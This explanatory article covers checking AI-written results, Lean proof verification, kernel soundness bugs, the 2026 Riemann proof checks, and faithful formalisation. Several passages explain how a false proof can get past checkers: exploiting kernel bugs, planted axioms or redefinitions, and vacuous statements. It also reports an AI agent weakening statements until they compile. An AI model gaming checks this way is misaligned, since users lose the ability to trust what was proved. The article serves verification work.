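# Checking AI-written proofs and certifying AI judgement where results cannot be checked

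## Checking a result and certifying the judge that produced it

Checking an answer from an artificial intelligence (AI) system can give a person grounds for relying on it, and so can certifying the system. Checking a result means deciding whether a particular output is right, regardless of who or what produced it. Certifying a judge means establishing that its outputs of a given kind can be relied on without checking each one. Shoppers check a result when they add up a receipt, whereas patients mostly rely on certification when they trust a doctor.

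AI systems now produce so much work that people have to choose in practice between checking a result and certifying the judge that produced it. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) reports that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released 719 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts at once in October 2026. About 42% of the main results came with a version in Lean, a language precise enough for a program to check every step of a proof. A reader can check those results by running the program, but someone has to read the arguments for the rest or trust the system that wrote them.

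### A result that carries its own evidence

The number 2^67 − 1, or 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, is composite, meaning it is the product of smaller whole numbers, and the proof fits on one line.

2^67 − 1 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

Anyone can multiply this out by hand with 108 single-digit products and some careful adding. Finding the factors is far more work. Someone who tried the odd numbers in turn would make nearly 97 million divisions before reaching the smaller factor. Faster methods exist, but the reader can check the product without knowing which method was used. The product is the same whether the factors came from a theorem, a lucky guess or a language model that is wrong nine times in ten.

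The two factors are a certificate, extra information that makes a result quick to check. Cook's *Automation and Validation* also mentions certificates for optimisation problems, solutions of equations and prime numbers. Cook distinguishes certificates from consistency checks, which a correct answer must pass but a wrong one may pass too. For example, the two factors end in 721 and 287, and 721 × 287 = 206,927, which ends in 927, as does the number being factored. Any other ending would have exposed an error, but this one proves very little, because many wrong factors also end in 721 and 287.

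A certificate also works in only one direction, since a failed check does not disprove the statement. Had the full product come out wrong, the reader would have learned only that these factors were wrong, not whether 2^67 − 1 is prime. An unreliable source is still usable because, as Eigner and colleagues put it, a mistake by the finder can make the check fail but cannot make a false statement pass. Formal proof works the same way, with a small program called the kernel doing the check instead of multiplication.

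### When nothing in the output shows that it is right

Suppose a health service can afford one of two treatments and asks an AI which to fund. The AI recommends treatment A and gives a page of reasons. The service cannot check this answer with a calculation. A system with poor judgement could have written an equally fluent page in favour of B, because AI output is, in Cook's phrase, "plausible by construction". The outcome will not settle the question cleanly either. If the service funds A, it will see how patients fare on A but not what the same money would have done for patients on B.

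The evidence therefore has to be about the adviser, such as how often its earlier recommendations agreed with clinical trials that reported afterwards, and whether its answer changes when someone reorders the options. Organisations face the same difficulty with people. *Easy To Hard Discipline Academic Careers Paths*, an essay on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes the usual solution in management, which is to try people first on minor work that is easy to judge, then slowly move those who do well to similar work that matters more and is harder to judge. Each promotion assumes that good performance in the old job predicts good performance in the new one, and this assumption is safer the more similar the jobs are.

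Certification establishes how often a system is right. If good evidence shows that it is right 90% of the time, about 100 of its next 1,000 recommendations will be wrong, and nobody will know which. According to Cook, the value of such a system depends on having a way to identify the wrong ones. Suppose a checker accepts every correct recommendation and 5% of the wrong ones (its false-acceptance rate). It would accept 905 of the 1,000, including 5 wrong ones, so the error rate among accepted recommendations would fall from 10% to about 0.6%.

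But somebody has to establish the 5% by running the checker on cases with known ground truth, meaning correct answers obtained independently of the system under test. If the checker is itself a language model, checking the result still depends on certifying a judge. The 5% also applies only to a single attempt. If a system submits twenty wrong answers and the checker's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. When the check is a correctly performed multiplication, a wrong answer fails no matter how many times the system tries.

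### The claim, the artefact and the verdict

A faultless checker can still mislead, because what it checks may differ from what the user wanted to know. Eigner and colleagues describe every check as involving three objects. The claim is what the author states. The artefact is what someone runs, such as a formal theorem, a statistical script or a simulation. The verdict is what the tool returns, such as "proof accepted" or "p < 0.05". A well-validated tool ensures that the verdict is correct for the artefact. No tool ensures that the artefact states the claim correctly, so a verdict can be correct about the artefact without applying to the claim.

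For 2^67 − 1 the gap between claim and artefact is almost nothing, since being composite means having such a factorisation. In the funding decision the gap is very large. An analyst can turn "A is the better use of the money" into a spreadsheet of costs and years of healthy life, and a second analyst can confirm every sum in it. Checking the sums does not show whether the survival figures apply to local patients, or whether years of healthy life are the right thing to count. Similarly, agreement between two statistical packages shows that the computation is right for the data and model supplied, but not whether they were the right data and model.

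A small trial by Eigner and colleagues shows that this gap can arise even with a simple claim. They gave an AI agent the claim that the maximum of f(x) = x·e^(−x) for x ≥ 0 is 0.37. The derivative, (1 − x)·e^(−x), is positive below x = 1 and negative above it, so the maximum is f(1) = 1/e = 0.36788… The claim is therefore false if 0.37 is meant as an exact value and true if it is rounded, and only the person who wrote it knows which was meant. The agent separated the two readings and passed both to three mathematical tools. Lean and the Wolfram Language proved the exact reading false and the rounded reading true. MATLAB found the value at x = 1 but could not show that no other value is larger, so its result was inconclusive for both readings.

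Adding tools does not remove this dependence on the author, because two systems that misread a claim in the same way will agree with each other. In this trial, a single AI wrote the input for all three systems. The trial covered two short claims and did not measure how often the procedure catches a mismatch, but the distinction between the two gaps does not depend on that measurement. In mathematics, the question of whether a formal statement has the same meaning as the original is called faithfulness.

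### Sorting a task before choosing a method

Before looking for evidence, it helps to ask what kind of check the task allows.

| Check available | Example | What a favourable result establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Factors of a number; a formal proof | The statement checked is true | Whether it is the statement the user meant |
| Exact, but only against a model of the world | Proof that a drone's avoidance software prevents collisions | The software is safe if the model holds | Whether the model holds |
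| Fallible or expensive | Tests of a program; expert review of a proof in ordinary language | Nobody has found an error so far | Errors that the tests or reviewers miss |
| Outcome known later | A forecast; a prediction about a diet | Nothing today; a track record in time | Whether this prediction is right |
| No outcome ever | Which of two treatments deserved the money | Nothing about this answer directly | Whether success on other questions carries over |

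The second row is easy to mistake for the first. While working for Amazon's drone programme, Cook looked into formally verified collision-avoidance software. The verification guaranteed correct behaviour for two objects flying at precisely constant velocity and precisely the same altitude. Cook points out that aircraft flying like that would not need collision avoidance. The proof was sound, but its assumptions were unrealistic. The same can happen with any plant model, which is the set of equations that stands in for a physical system.

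Checks in the third row often establish less than they appear to. Yang (2026), in *LLM's Verification Problem*, counts web search among the tasks that are easy to verify because a user can click a link to see whether it is real, but the user must read the page to learn whether it supports the sentence that cites it. Software tests can also miss errors. Eigner and colleagues note that when researchers made the tests in a standard coding benchmark more thorough, a substantial share of the solutions that had counted as correct failed.

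Most real tasks fall into more than one row. The advice on treatments contains sums that anyone can redo, readings of trial data that a statistician can review with some effort, a forecast of how many patients will take up the treatment, and a judgement about how much each person's benefit should count. It helps to classify each part separately and spend effort on the part that the decision depends on most. The harm an error could do matters as much as the type of check. The Straits Times' *How can we tell good AI from bad?* says the worst problems arise when quality is hard to judge and mistakes have serious consequences, as when structural calculations look fine but the building will collapse in its first storm.

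### Why "hard to verify" is several problems

Hard-to-verify tasks have little else in common, though people often speak of them as a single class, and a larger budget helps with only some of them. *Benchmarking Real Work*, an essay on measuring AI capabilities, calls a task "fuzzy" when it is hard to evaluate, either because the goal is unclear or because the goal is clear but it is hard to confirm that it was achieved.

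Checking is easiest to arrange when the only obstacle is expense. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Wei ranks tasks by how much work they take to check compared with how much they take to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. People know how to check all three, so they can pay for more checking when they need it.

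Checking a delayed result takes time. Wei's example is a novel diet, "Eat only bison and broccoli", which anyone can propose in a second but which would take years to test on a general population. Spending more allows a trial to include more participants, but it does not make a ten-year effect appear sooner. Spending more also reduces noise in measurement, with diminishing returns. Four times as many independent graders halve the random error in their average, but do not reduce a bias they all share.

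Scarce expertise is partly a matter of money. Money can pay for the time of the few people able to judge a piece of work, up to the hours they have, but it doesn't help when nobody can judge the work. Methods for that case are called scalable oversight. Hidden defects are a different problem, because a buyer can pay for repeated searches for security holes in a program and still not know that none remain.

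Other obstacles remain however much money or time is available. If nobody has decided what would make a strategy document "better", more graders will only produce more opinions, so somebody first has to choose the goal. Two officials may agree on every fact about treatments A and B and still rank them differently, because one gives more weight to the young. And once the health service has chosen one treatment, waiting will not show what result the other would have had. It could have paid for a randomised trial of both beforehand, which would have answered part of the question for patients like those in the trial.

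Preparation can move a task into a group that is easier to check. Wei gives the examples of an answer key for a mathematics competition and test cases for a program. Someone does the hard work of preparing them once, and each new solution can then be checked quickly. Sometimes preparation helps only in part. A list of famous Dutch footballers makes it easier to check answers to "Name a Dutch soccer player", but it doesn't help when the answer is a footballer who is not famous.

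### Why gradable tasks improve fastest

The type of check available also affects how good the AI is likely to be. In reinforcement learning, a system makes many attempts at a task, receives a score for each, and adjusts towards whatever scored well. Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, gives three requirements for this: the system must be able to start afresh, make many attempts, and receive an automatic reward for each one. Mathematics and programming meet these requirements, but AI lags in strategic work and work that draws on context and common sense, which meet them poorly. Wei states the idea as a "verifier's law", that the ease of training AI for a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. His conditions are that people agree on what a good solution is, and that solutions can be checked quickly, many at once and with little noise, and ranked by quality.

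Wei's main evidence is that AI has so far solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, and that these are easy to verify. This support is weaker than it looks because, as he also observes, a benchmark without an agreed, quick and reliable check would struggle to become popular. Slow progress on ungradable work would therefore have shown up in few places. The mechanism is still plausible, and it fits the pattern Karpathy describes.

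Progress of this kind can also leave a system dependent on its checker. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time on certain software tasks that take people years or decades, provided the tasks were easy to verify and needed few new ideas. For AI to succeed 90% of the time, he expected the tasks would have to be closer to hours or days long. A system that succeeds half the time on years-long tasks is very useful if its owner has a quick, dependable test for finding and discarding the failures, but without one the owner has a large piece of work that is as likely to be wrong as right.

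The health service should therefore be careful about what it infers from an adviser's published scores. Most of them come from tasks with an answer key, which are also the tasks developers can most easily train on. A manager who promotes a good junior assumes that people who do well at work that is easy to judge will also do well at work that is hard to judge. A system that has practised mainly on gradable tasks may have the first skill without the second, so high marks in mathematics are weak evidence of the quality of its advice on treatments.

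## Checking a machine-written formal proof

A formal proof is a certificate in the same sense as the two factors of 2^67 − 1, but it can run to millions of lines, and a program checks it. People write and check formal proofs with software called a proof assistant. The main example is Lean, created by the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura. New proofs in Lean can use definitions and theorems from Mathlib, a library that Lean's users maintain.

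On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was probably the best-known open problem in mathematics. The proof is about 17 million lines long, and the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reported that Alpöge published no readable version alongside it. Nobody can yet explain the whole argument, so anyone deciding whether to rely on it has to judge it by the code.

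### Statements as types, proofs as terms

Programming languages sort values into types. The number 3 has the type "natural number", and a type-checker rejects a program that divides 3 by a person's name. In Lean, statements are types too, and a proof of a statement is a term (an expression) that has that type. In *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), for example, a real number ρ has the type ℝ, and a proof h of ρ < 1 has the type ρ < 1. To check a proof, the kernel checks that the term has the claimed type.

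This proof of "p and q" from p and q takes two lines.

```
theorem both (p q : Prop) (hp : p) (hq : q) : p ∧ q :=
  And.intro hp hq
```

The brackets on the first line list what is given: two statements p and q, a proof hp of p, and a proof hq of q. The statement to prove, p ∧ q ("p and q"), follows the brackets. The second line is the proof. `And.intro`, one of Lean's basic rules, takes two statements a and b, a proof of a, and a proof of b, and its result has the type a ∧ b.

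Lean first fills in what the author left out, namely that a is p and b is q. The kernel then works through the complete term from left to right.

1. With p and q in place of a and b, the rule has the type p → q → p ∧ q. It takes a proof of p, then a proof of q, and returns a proof of p ∧ q.
2. The next item is hp, which has the type p, as the rule requires. What remains has the type q → p ∧ q.
3. The last item is hq, which has the type q. What remains has the type p ∧ q.
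4. This is the type on the first line, so the kernel accepts the proof.

If the author had written `And.intro hq hp`, the check would have failed at step 2, because `hq` has type `q` and the rule needs a proof of `p` as its first argument. The theorem would still have been true, but this term would not have proved it.

Longer proofs repeat this operation many times, and the kernel also has to calculate. To accept a proof that 2 + 2 = 4, it works out both sides and gets the same number. It must also handle the new types that a file introduces, many of which are defined inductively, by listing the ways to build their members. For example, every natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number. The kernel checks each inductive definition and derives the rules for reasoning about the type. The code that does this is intricate, and a serious bug in it became known in July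 2026.

### Why the search need not be trusted

People and AI systems usually write tactics rather than terms. Tactics are commands that transform the current goal until nothing remains to prove. For the theorem above, the tactic `constructor` splits p ∧ q into two goals, p and q, and the commands `exact hp` and `exact hq` prove them. Lean builds the same term as before and passes it to the kernel.

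Some tactics search through thousands of combinations of known theorems, and an AI system may make hundreds of failed attempts before one works. The kernel receives only the finished term. If a tactic has a bug or a model produces a wrong step, the resulting term has the wrong type and the kernel rejects it. As with the multiplication, repeated attempts don't help a wrong proof pass as long as the kernel is correct.

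They do help when the kernel has a bug. A system that makes a million attempts has a million chances to hit the bug, and training that rewards every proof the kernel accepts, if that is how the system is trained, also rewards proofs that exploit the bug.

A Lean file also differs from a pair of factors because it is a program. It can define its own notation and tactics, which run on the checker's computer during the build, in the same process as the kernel. *AXLE* (2026), which describes a cloud service for checking Lean proofs, warns that such code can add declarations to Lean's environment without a kernel check, making an invalid proof look valid. A successful build is therefore not enough to verify an AI-written proof. The checker also lists the axioms, looks for steps that are unfinished or bypass the kernel, compares the theorem with a reference statement, and runs other kernels on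 an exported copy.

### Building the proof and listing its axioms

A successful build shows that the files are complete and that Lean found no errors in them. The person checking should use an official copy of Mathlib, since someone could have planted a false theorem in an altered copy. They should also run the build in a sandbox, because it runs the author's code.

The MIT mathematician Sutherland (2026) recorded the results of the checks on Alpöge's proof as they came in, in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 files compiled without error on the day of release, under Lean 4.33.1, and all 8,322 Mathlib files matched the official ones byte for byte. Volunteers also built the proof a second time in a sandbox without network access, which produced exactly the same exported proof, according to Maier (2026) in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis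 in 17 Million Lines*.

Proofs of this size had compiled before. Earlier in 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in eleven days to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, using about 29,500 intermediate theorems. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a human project to formalise the same theorem, compiled the code himself.

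The next step is to list the axioms. An axiom in Lean is a statement that the kernel accepts without proof, and any file can add one. These two lines compile once Mathlib is loaded:

```
axiom shortcut : RiemannHypothesis
theorem done : RiemannHypothesis := shortcut
```

The kernel correctly accepts the theorem, because it follows from the axiom. The command `#print axioms done` exposes the trick by listing every axiom the theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. Ordinary mathematics needs at most three axioms, which the Lean reference manual describes as standard and benign. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` lets an author treat related objects as equal, as when 1/2 and 2/4 count as the same fraction. `Classical.choice` picks a member from any type that has one.

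Unfinished steps appear in the same list. If an author writes `sorry` in place of a missing proof, the file still compiles with a warning, but the list includes the axiom `sorryAx`. If the list includes `Lean.trustCompiler`, Lean settled some step by running compiled code and accepting the result, without the kernel repeating the calculation. The theorem then depends on the compiler being correct, and the compiler is a far larger program than the kernel.

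Sutherland found that Alpöge's five main theorems depend only on the three standard axioms. Maier adds that a text search of the source showed no `sorry`, no new axioms and none of the commands that bypass the kernel. Some parts of the proof skip the checks that Lean normally makes before passing a term to the kernel. This is legitimate, but it means that those parts rely entirely on the kernel being sound.

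### Comparing the theorem with a reference statement

A clean list of axioms does not show what the theorem says. Consider a file that leaves Mathlib out and begins like this:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop := True
theorem riemannHypothesis : RiemannHypothesis := trivial
```

It compiles and uses no axioms, but it proves nothing about prime numbers, because the first line gives the famous name to the statement "true". A reader could easily miss such a redefinition among 17 million lines. In a forum discussion, Rute (2025) asked for a tool that would compare a proof with a trusted reference, and argued that the Lean developers should treat any failure of the tool as seriously as a bug in the kernel.

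Comparator, a tool from the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), the non-profit that develops Lean, checks a submitted proof against a short "challenge" file. This file imports only Mathlib and states the theorem, with `sorry` in place of the proof. Comparator checks that the submitted library proves a theorem with exactly that statement, built from the same definitions, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. It then has a kernel recheck the proof.

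Mathlib already contained a short definition of the Riemann Hypothesis, which served as the reference and which Sutherland reproduces. In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither a negative even integer nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The negative even integers are the "trivial" zeros, which Riemann's conjecture leaves out. The condition s ≠ 1 is there because the zeta function has no value at 1, but a Lean function has to return something for every input. Mathlib therefore assigns a value at 1, and the condition stops that choice from affecting the statement.

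Reading this definition is not enough, because it relies on Mathlib's zeta function, `riemannZeta`, which relies on other definitions. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement of 21 November, says that experts in both Lean and number theory had vetted the definition. Maier reports that volunteers also read the relevant Mathlib definitions after the release. They wrote a challenge file, and two separate programs, Comparator and a comparison mode of the checker con-leche, found that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

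The other four theorems are versions of the generalised Riemann Hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. They do not cover the wider families of functions that mathematicians often include in the generalised hypothesis. The joint statement certifies only the original hypothesis. The comparison was unusually easy because Mathlib had a vetted definition. Translation errors are much more likely when someone has to write the formal statement from scratch.

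### Running other kernels on an export

In the last stage, an export program writes all the definitions and proof terms from Lean to a data file. The file contains no tactics or other programs, so nothing in it can run and interfere with the check. A separate kernel then reads the file and checks every declaration.

The export of the Riemann proof is about 62 gigabytes. Nanoda, a kernel Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, accepted it in just under 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Con-leche accepted its roughly 1.5 million declarations in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads. Sutherland published the files and commands, so anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the checks without building the proof.

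For smaller projects, the process is now nearly automatic. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Lean 4.35.0 introduced the `lake check` command, which exports a project and rechecks it with the official kernel in a sandbox. Adding `--paranoid` runs four more kernels, plus a hardened version of the official one that stops if its memory becomes corrupted, since continuing could produce a wrong answer.

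### Bugs in kernels

A kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. The usual reason for running several kernels written in different programming languages is that a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*). But in July 2026 a false proof passed two kernels by exploiting a different bug in each.

The false proof claimed to refute the Collatz conjecture, which says that repeatedly halving any positive whole number when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, eventually gives 1. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", produced with AI assistance and containing no `sorry`, and the official kernel accepted it.

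The developers' postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, explains the bug. A type can take parameters, as "list of numbers" takes the parameter "numbers". Kumar's proof used an inductive type with a parameter that played no part in building its members. While processing a definition that nested this type inside another, the kernel built a temporary helper type that omitted the unused parameter, so it never checked the expression supplied for that parameter. A nonsensical expression there was enough to prove False, Lean's name for a statement that should have no proof. Every other statement follows from False, including the negation of the Collatz conjecture.

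Bailey's kernel, nanoda, did check that expression, but wrongly accepted it because of an unrelated bug in how it handled the operation that extracts one component from a structure. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and a fix had come out about a week before the Lean bug was reported, so only out-of-date versions of nanoda accepted the false proof. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for inductive types is a port of the official code.

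With the help of the model GPT-5.6 Sol, Patrick Hulin found another bug that could make the kernel accept a proof of False, but only if a malicious program ran in the same process as the kernel. Exporting a proof removes that program, so the bug did not affect people using Comparator, according to the Lean (2026) release notes of 22 July. Exporting does not stop Kumar's attack, because the attack was in the term, which is kept in the export. The notes published six days later, after Kumar's disproof, warn that a proof could exploit his bug even when the user ran Comparator.

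Faults outside Lean's kernel can also mislead users. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean's editor displaying check marks beside a bogus proof because of an error in a function that cuts up strings. The security company found the error while trying out an AI code-review tool with GPT-5.6. The error affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, the version used for the Riemann proof. Users can avoid relying on the editor's display by inspecting the axioms and rechecking an export.

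Researchers have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, as Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* acknowledges in its discussion of the Collatz episode. *Lean4Lean*, a paper on verifying a Lean checker in Lean, cites a public list of critical bugs kept by the developers of Rocq, another proof assistant.

There are fewer independent kernels than programs, and they vary in quality. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that tests them, listed 36 entries in late November 2026. The official kernel and nanoda both rejected all 97 invalid test proofs, but a kernel written in Fortran accepted six. Kernels can also reject valid proofs, as lean4lean did with seven of the 150 in the test set. A perfect score is evidence against known kinds of fault, but it doesn't show how likely unknown ones are, because someone had to think of each test.

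A second kernel protects better against an AI system's accidental mistakes than against a system that searches for whatever the checkers accept. An accidental mistake would pass only if it hit a bug in the first kernel and, in the same place, a bug in the second, which is very improbable. Such a search can look for a bug in each kernel and combine them, as Kumar's proof did, so the chance that both kernels fail is no longer the product of two small probabilities. Running current versions helps, and so does using a kernel written or repaired after the proof came out, because the prover had no opportunity to fit the proof to it.

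Inspecting the code also helps, at least for now. The Collatz exploit had to send a definition directly to the kernel to reach the bug, and code that does this looks suspicious. The essay *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* says that everyone who reviewed the Collatz proof could spot the cheat, and so could Claude. Its author bets that within a year a false Lean proof will get past both human and AI reviewers.

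### Kernels that come with a proof

Testing can find bugs in a kernel but cannot show that none remain. Con-leche is an attempt to prove the kernel correct instead. Claude wrote both the program and its proof, and de Moura says Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO supervised the work heavily.

The theorem about con-leche is that every collection of definitions and proofs it accepts has a model in set theory, meaning that there are mathematical sets the definitions can stand for, and all the accepted theorems are true of them. False is not true of anything, so con-leche can never accept a proof of False. This rules out bugs like Kumar's, which let a prover establish False and then derive any theorem from it. Con-leche provides this guarantee without being slow. It executes about 0.69 times as many instructions as the official kernel when checking all of Mathlib.

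The guarantee would fail if the set theory behind the model were contradictory. Lean's logic is consistent exactly when standard set theory, with infinitely many very large sets called inaccessible cardinals added, is consistent. Few mathematicians worry about this assumption. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent system as strong as Lean cannot prove its own consistency.

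The official Lean kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so a bug in that kernel could in principle have let a faulty proof through. Someone also has to read the theorem about con-leche and agree that it says what a user needs. Acceptance by con-leche rests on that theorem and not on the reliability of Claude, which wrote both con-leche and the Riemann proof. Nanoda, a checker with a different author, provides another check.

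The theorem also describes con-leche's source code, but a computer runs a compiled version, so an error in Lean's compiler or in the routines for handling large numbers could still produce a wrong verdict. Con-ron, a Rust translation of con-leche that Breitner made using AI, addresses this risk. Breitner used a tool called Aeneas to prove that con-ron follows con-leche's checking algorithm. De Moura considers it very unlikely that the Rust compiler would have the same bug as Lean's. Using both programs therefore protects against compiler errors, but they should not count as two independent designs, because con-ron is a translation of con-leche.

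Verified checkers can also decline a proof, which means they give no verdict on whether it is correct. When Sutherland first ran the versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36.0, both stopped because they did not support one of the types in the Riemann proof. A newer version of con-leche supported that type and accepted the proof. Someone summarizing the results carelessly could easily report a declined proof as a rejection or leave it out.

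### The status of the Riemann proof

In their joint statement of 21 November, the communities expressed "full confidence" in the proof and declared that it met the four criteria set out on Buzzard's Xena Project blog nine days earlier. The formal statement had to be correct, the library had to compile, the code had to prove that statement and not some other, and the proof had to be valid.

| Check | What it guards against | Result by the morning of 22 November |
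|---|---|---|
| Build of all 175,187 files | Missing or broken parts | No errors |
| List of axioms | Hidden assumptions and unfinished steps | Three standard axioms only |
| Official kernel, rerun on the compiled files | Declarations added without a check | Accepted every file |
| Statement comparison by Comparator and con-leche | A theorem that is not the real hypothesis | Exact match in both |
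| nanoda, on the export | Bugs in the official kernel; malicious code | Accepted |
| lean4lean, on the compiled files | Some bugs in the official kernel | Accepted, five files only with a raised step limit |
| con-leche and con-ron, on the export | Programming errors in a kernel; compiler faults | Accepted |
| Official kernel, ordinary and hardened, on the export | Malicious code; memory corruption | Reports differ |
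| Kernel stage of Comparator on the main proof | Malicious code, with the statement checked in the same run | Still running |

The two accounts differ on the official kernel. The joint statement lists it among the checkers that had passed the exported proof. Maier writes that, as of the following morning, neither the official kernel's runs on the export nor the kernel stage of Comparator had produced a result. The communities may have meant the earlier run, in which the official kernel rechecked every compiled file, or a run on another machine. Maier reports no rejection by any checker, but neither account records how the unfinished runs ended. It is therefore unconfirmed whether the full Comparator run, which Buzzard had said he was waiting for, was completed.

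These kernels use a single thread and take many hours on a proof this long, so an unfinished run is not evidence of a problem. Even without that run, the proof could be wrong only if the official kernel had accepted a bad declaration in the compiled files and nanoda and con-leche had both accepted it in the export. Other researchers have also combined the proof with earlier work to obtain Robin's inequality, a statement about sums of divisors that is equivalent to the hypothesis. Maier reports that this combined result passed a complete Comparator run, which should have covered Alpöge's proof as well, since the inequality was derived from his theorem. Sutherland told *Scientific American* that the chance of anything fishy was "approximately zero", and the evidence supports him.

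The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has not decided whether to award the prize. According to the International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, the institute's rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years after publication. An archive of code and a four-page note on a personal website do not obviously meet the publication requirement. In December the International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quoted the institute's president, Martin Bridson, as saying that the rules came from a "pre-AI era", and reported that the institute would make no award until formal verification was complete.

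## Checking that the proved statement is the one that was meant

Most statements have no vetted formal definition like the one Mathlib had for the Riemann Hypothesis. A person, or often an AI, has to translate them from English into Lean, and the translation may change their meaning.

### Why the kernel cannot settle the question

The kernel checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement, but it does not check whether that statement matches the English sentence it was meant to express. The English sentence may appear in the file as a comment, but Lean skips comments, so the kernel would accept the same proof even if the comment contradicted the formal statement.

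A second program could compare the English with the Lean, but it could never be as dependable as a kernel. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. No algorithm can do that for every program. Their result concerns methods that must work on every text, so it doesn't rule out a person or an AI translating a particular sentence correctly, or a reader confirming that the translation is right.

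### Three ways a statement goes wrong

Some errors come from Lean's conventions. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean must return a natural number for every input, so Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0. The familiar rule (a − b) + b = a therefore fails for a = 3 and b = 5, because Lean computes (3 − 5) + 5 = 0 + 5 = 5. The author can repair the statement by using integers or by adding the condition b ≤ a. The same convention can also make a claim true for the wrong reason, as with a − b ≥ 0, which holds in Lean for all natural numbers a and b.

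Division by zero also gives 0, as does the real square root of a negative number. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) gives an example that is harder to spot. A textbook says that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Some matrices have no inverse, and Mathlib defines their inverse as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the Lean version but does not contain the identity.

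A theorem can also be empty because nothing satisfies its hypotheses. This one compiles with Mathlib loaded:

```
theorem hollow (n : ℕ) (h : n < 0) : RiemannHypothesis :=
  absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)
```

A theorem might state that if some natural number is less than zero, the Riemann Hypothesis is true. Since no natural number is less than zero, the theorem holds whatever its conclusion is, and its proof has nothing to do with prime numbers. Real cases are less obvious. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes one from CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems. The translator wanted N to be the smallest period of a sequence and wrote that no number below N is a period. But zero is below N, and every sequence has period zero because shifting it by zero places changes nothing, so no sequence could meet the condition.

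The third kind of error is an omission. An example is the claim that x + 1/x ≥ 2 for every positive real number x, with equality only when x = 1. If the translation leaves out "positive", the statement is false, since x = −1 gives −2. If it leaves out the clause about equality, the statement is true and has a short proof, but it is only half the theorem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a case involving problem 124 on a list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The formal version was weaker than the question Erdős intended, and nobody noticed until Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic, found a trivial proof of it.

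If the kernel is sound, an accepted proof shows that the formal statement is true, which rules out translations that turned the original claim into a falsehood. The translation can still have produced a different true statement, such as an empty or weakened theorem, which is often easier to prove. A surprisingly short proof of a hard problem is therefore a reason to reread the statement.

### Why revising until the code compiles causes drift

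An AI translator usually writes a draft, compiles it, and revises it in response to the error messages until it compiles. When Lean reports something it could not process, the AI can find the correct way to express it or simplify the statement until the error disappears. Either change can make the code compile, so successful compilation does not show which one the AI made.

Zhang and colleagues had an agent built on GPT-5.2 translate 227 textbook statements into code, using every combination of three tools: drafts from a specialised translator, search, and compiler feedback. Checking whether the code compiled did not require a language model, but faithfulness had to be judged. The researchers counted a translation as faithful only if GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both gave it at least 9 out of 10.

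With no tools, 54 translations compiled and the judges accepted 45 of them. With compiler feedback alone, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127. Feedback also raised the number that compiled but were rejected from 9 to 76. Averaged over the other tools, feedback raised the compilation rate by 49.3 percentage points, and 22.1 of those points were translations that the judges rejected. The agent was instructed to check the meaning before finishing, but the surrounding program ended the run as soon as Lean reported success.

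One of the agent's outputs replaced a theorem's condition with one that is always true. The original theorem required a function to send every loop in a region to a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing zero. The Lean version required only that some shrinkable loop exist, and did not mention the loop the function produced. Such a loop always exists, because a loop that stays at one point qualifies.

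Translations from long runs deserve more suspicion. When the agent had compiler feedback, 82.9% of translations from runs of one or two steps passed the judges, compared with 11.5% from runs of 19 to 24 steps. Difficulty must explain part of this fall, since hard statements take more steps, but without feedback the pass rate fell only from 34.5% to 18.9%. Giving the agent search as well as feedback cut the number of translations that compiled but were rejected from 76 to 57, perhaps because an agent that can find the right definition has less need to simplify the statement.

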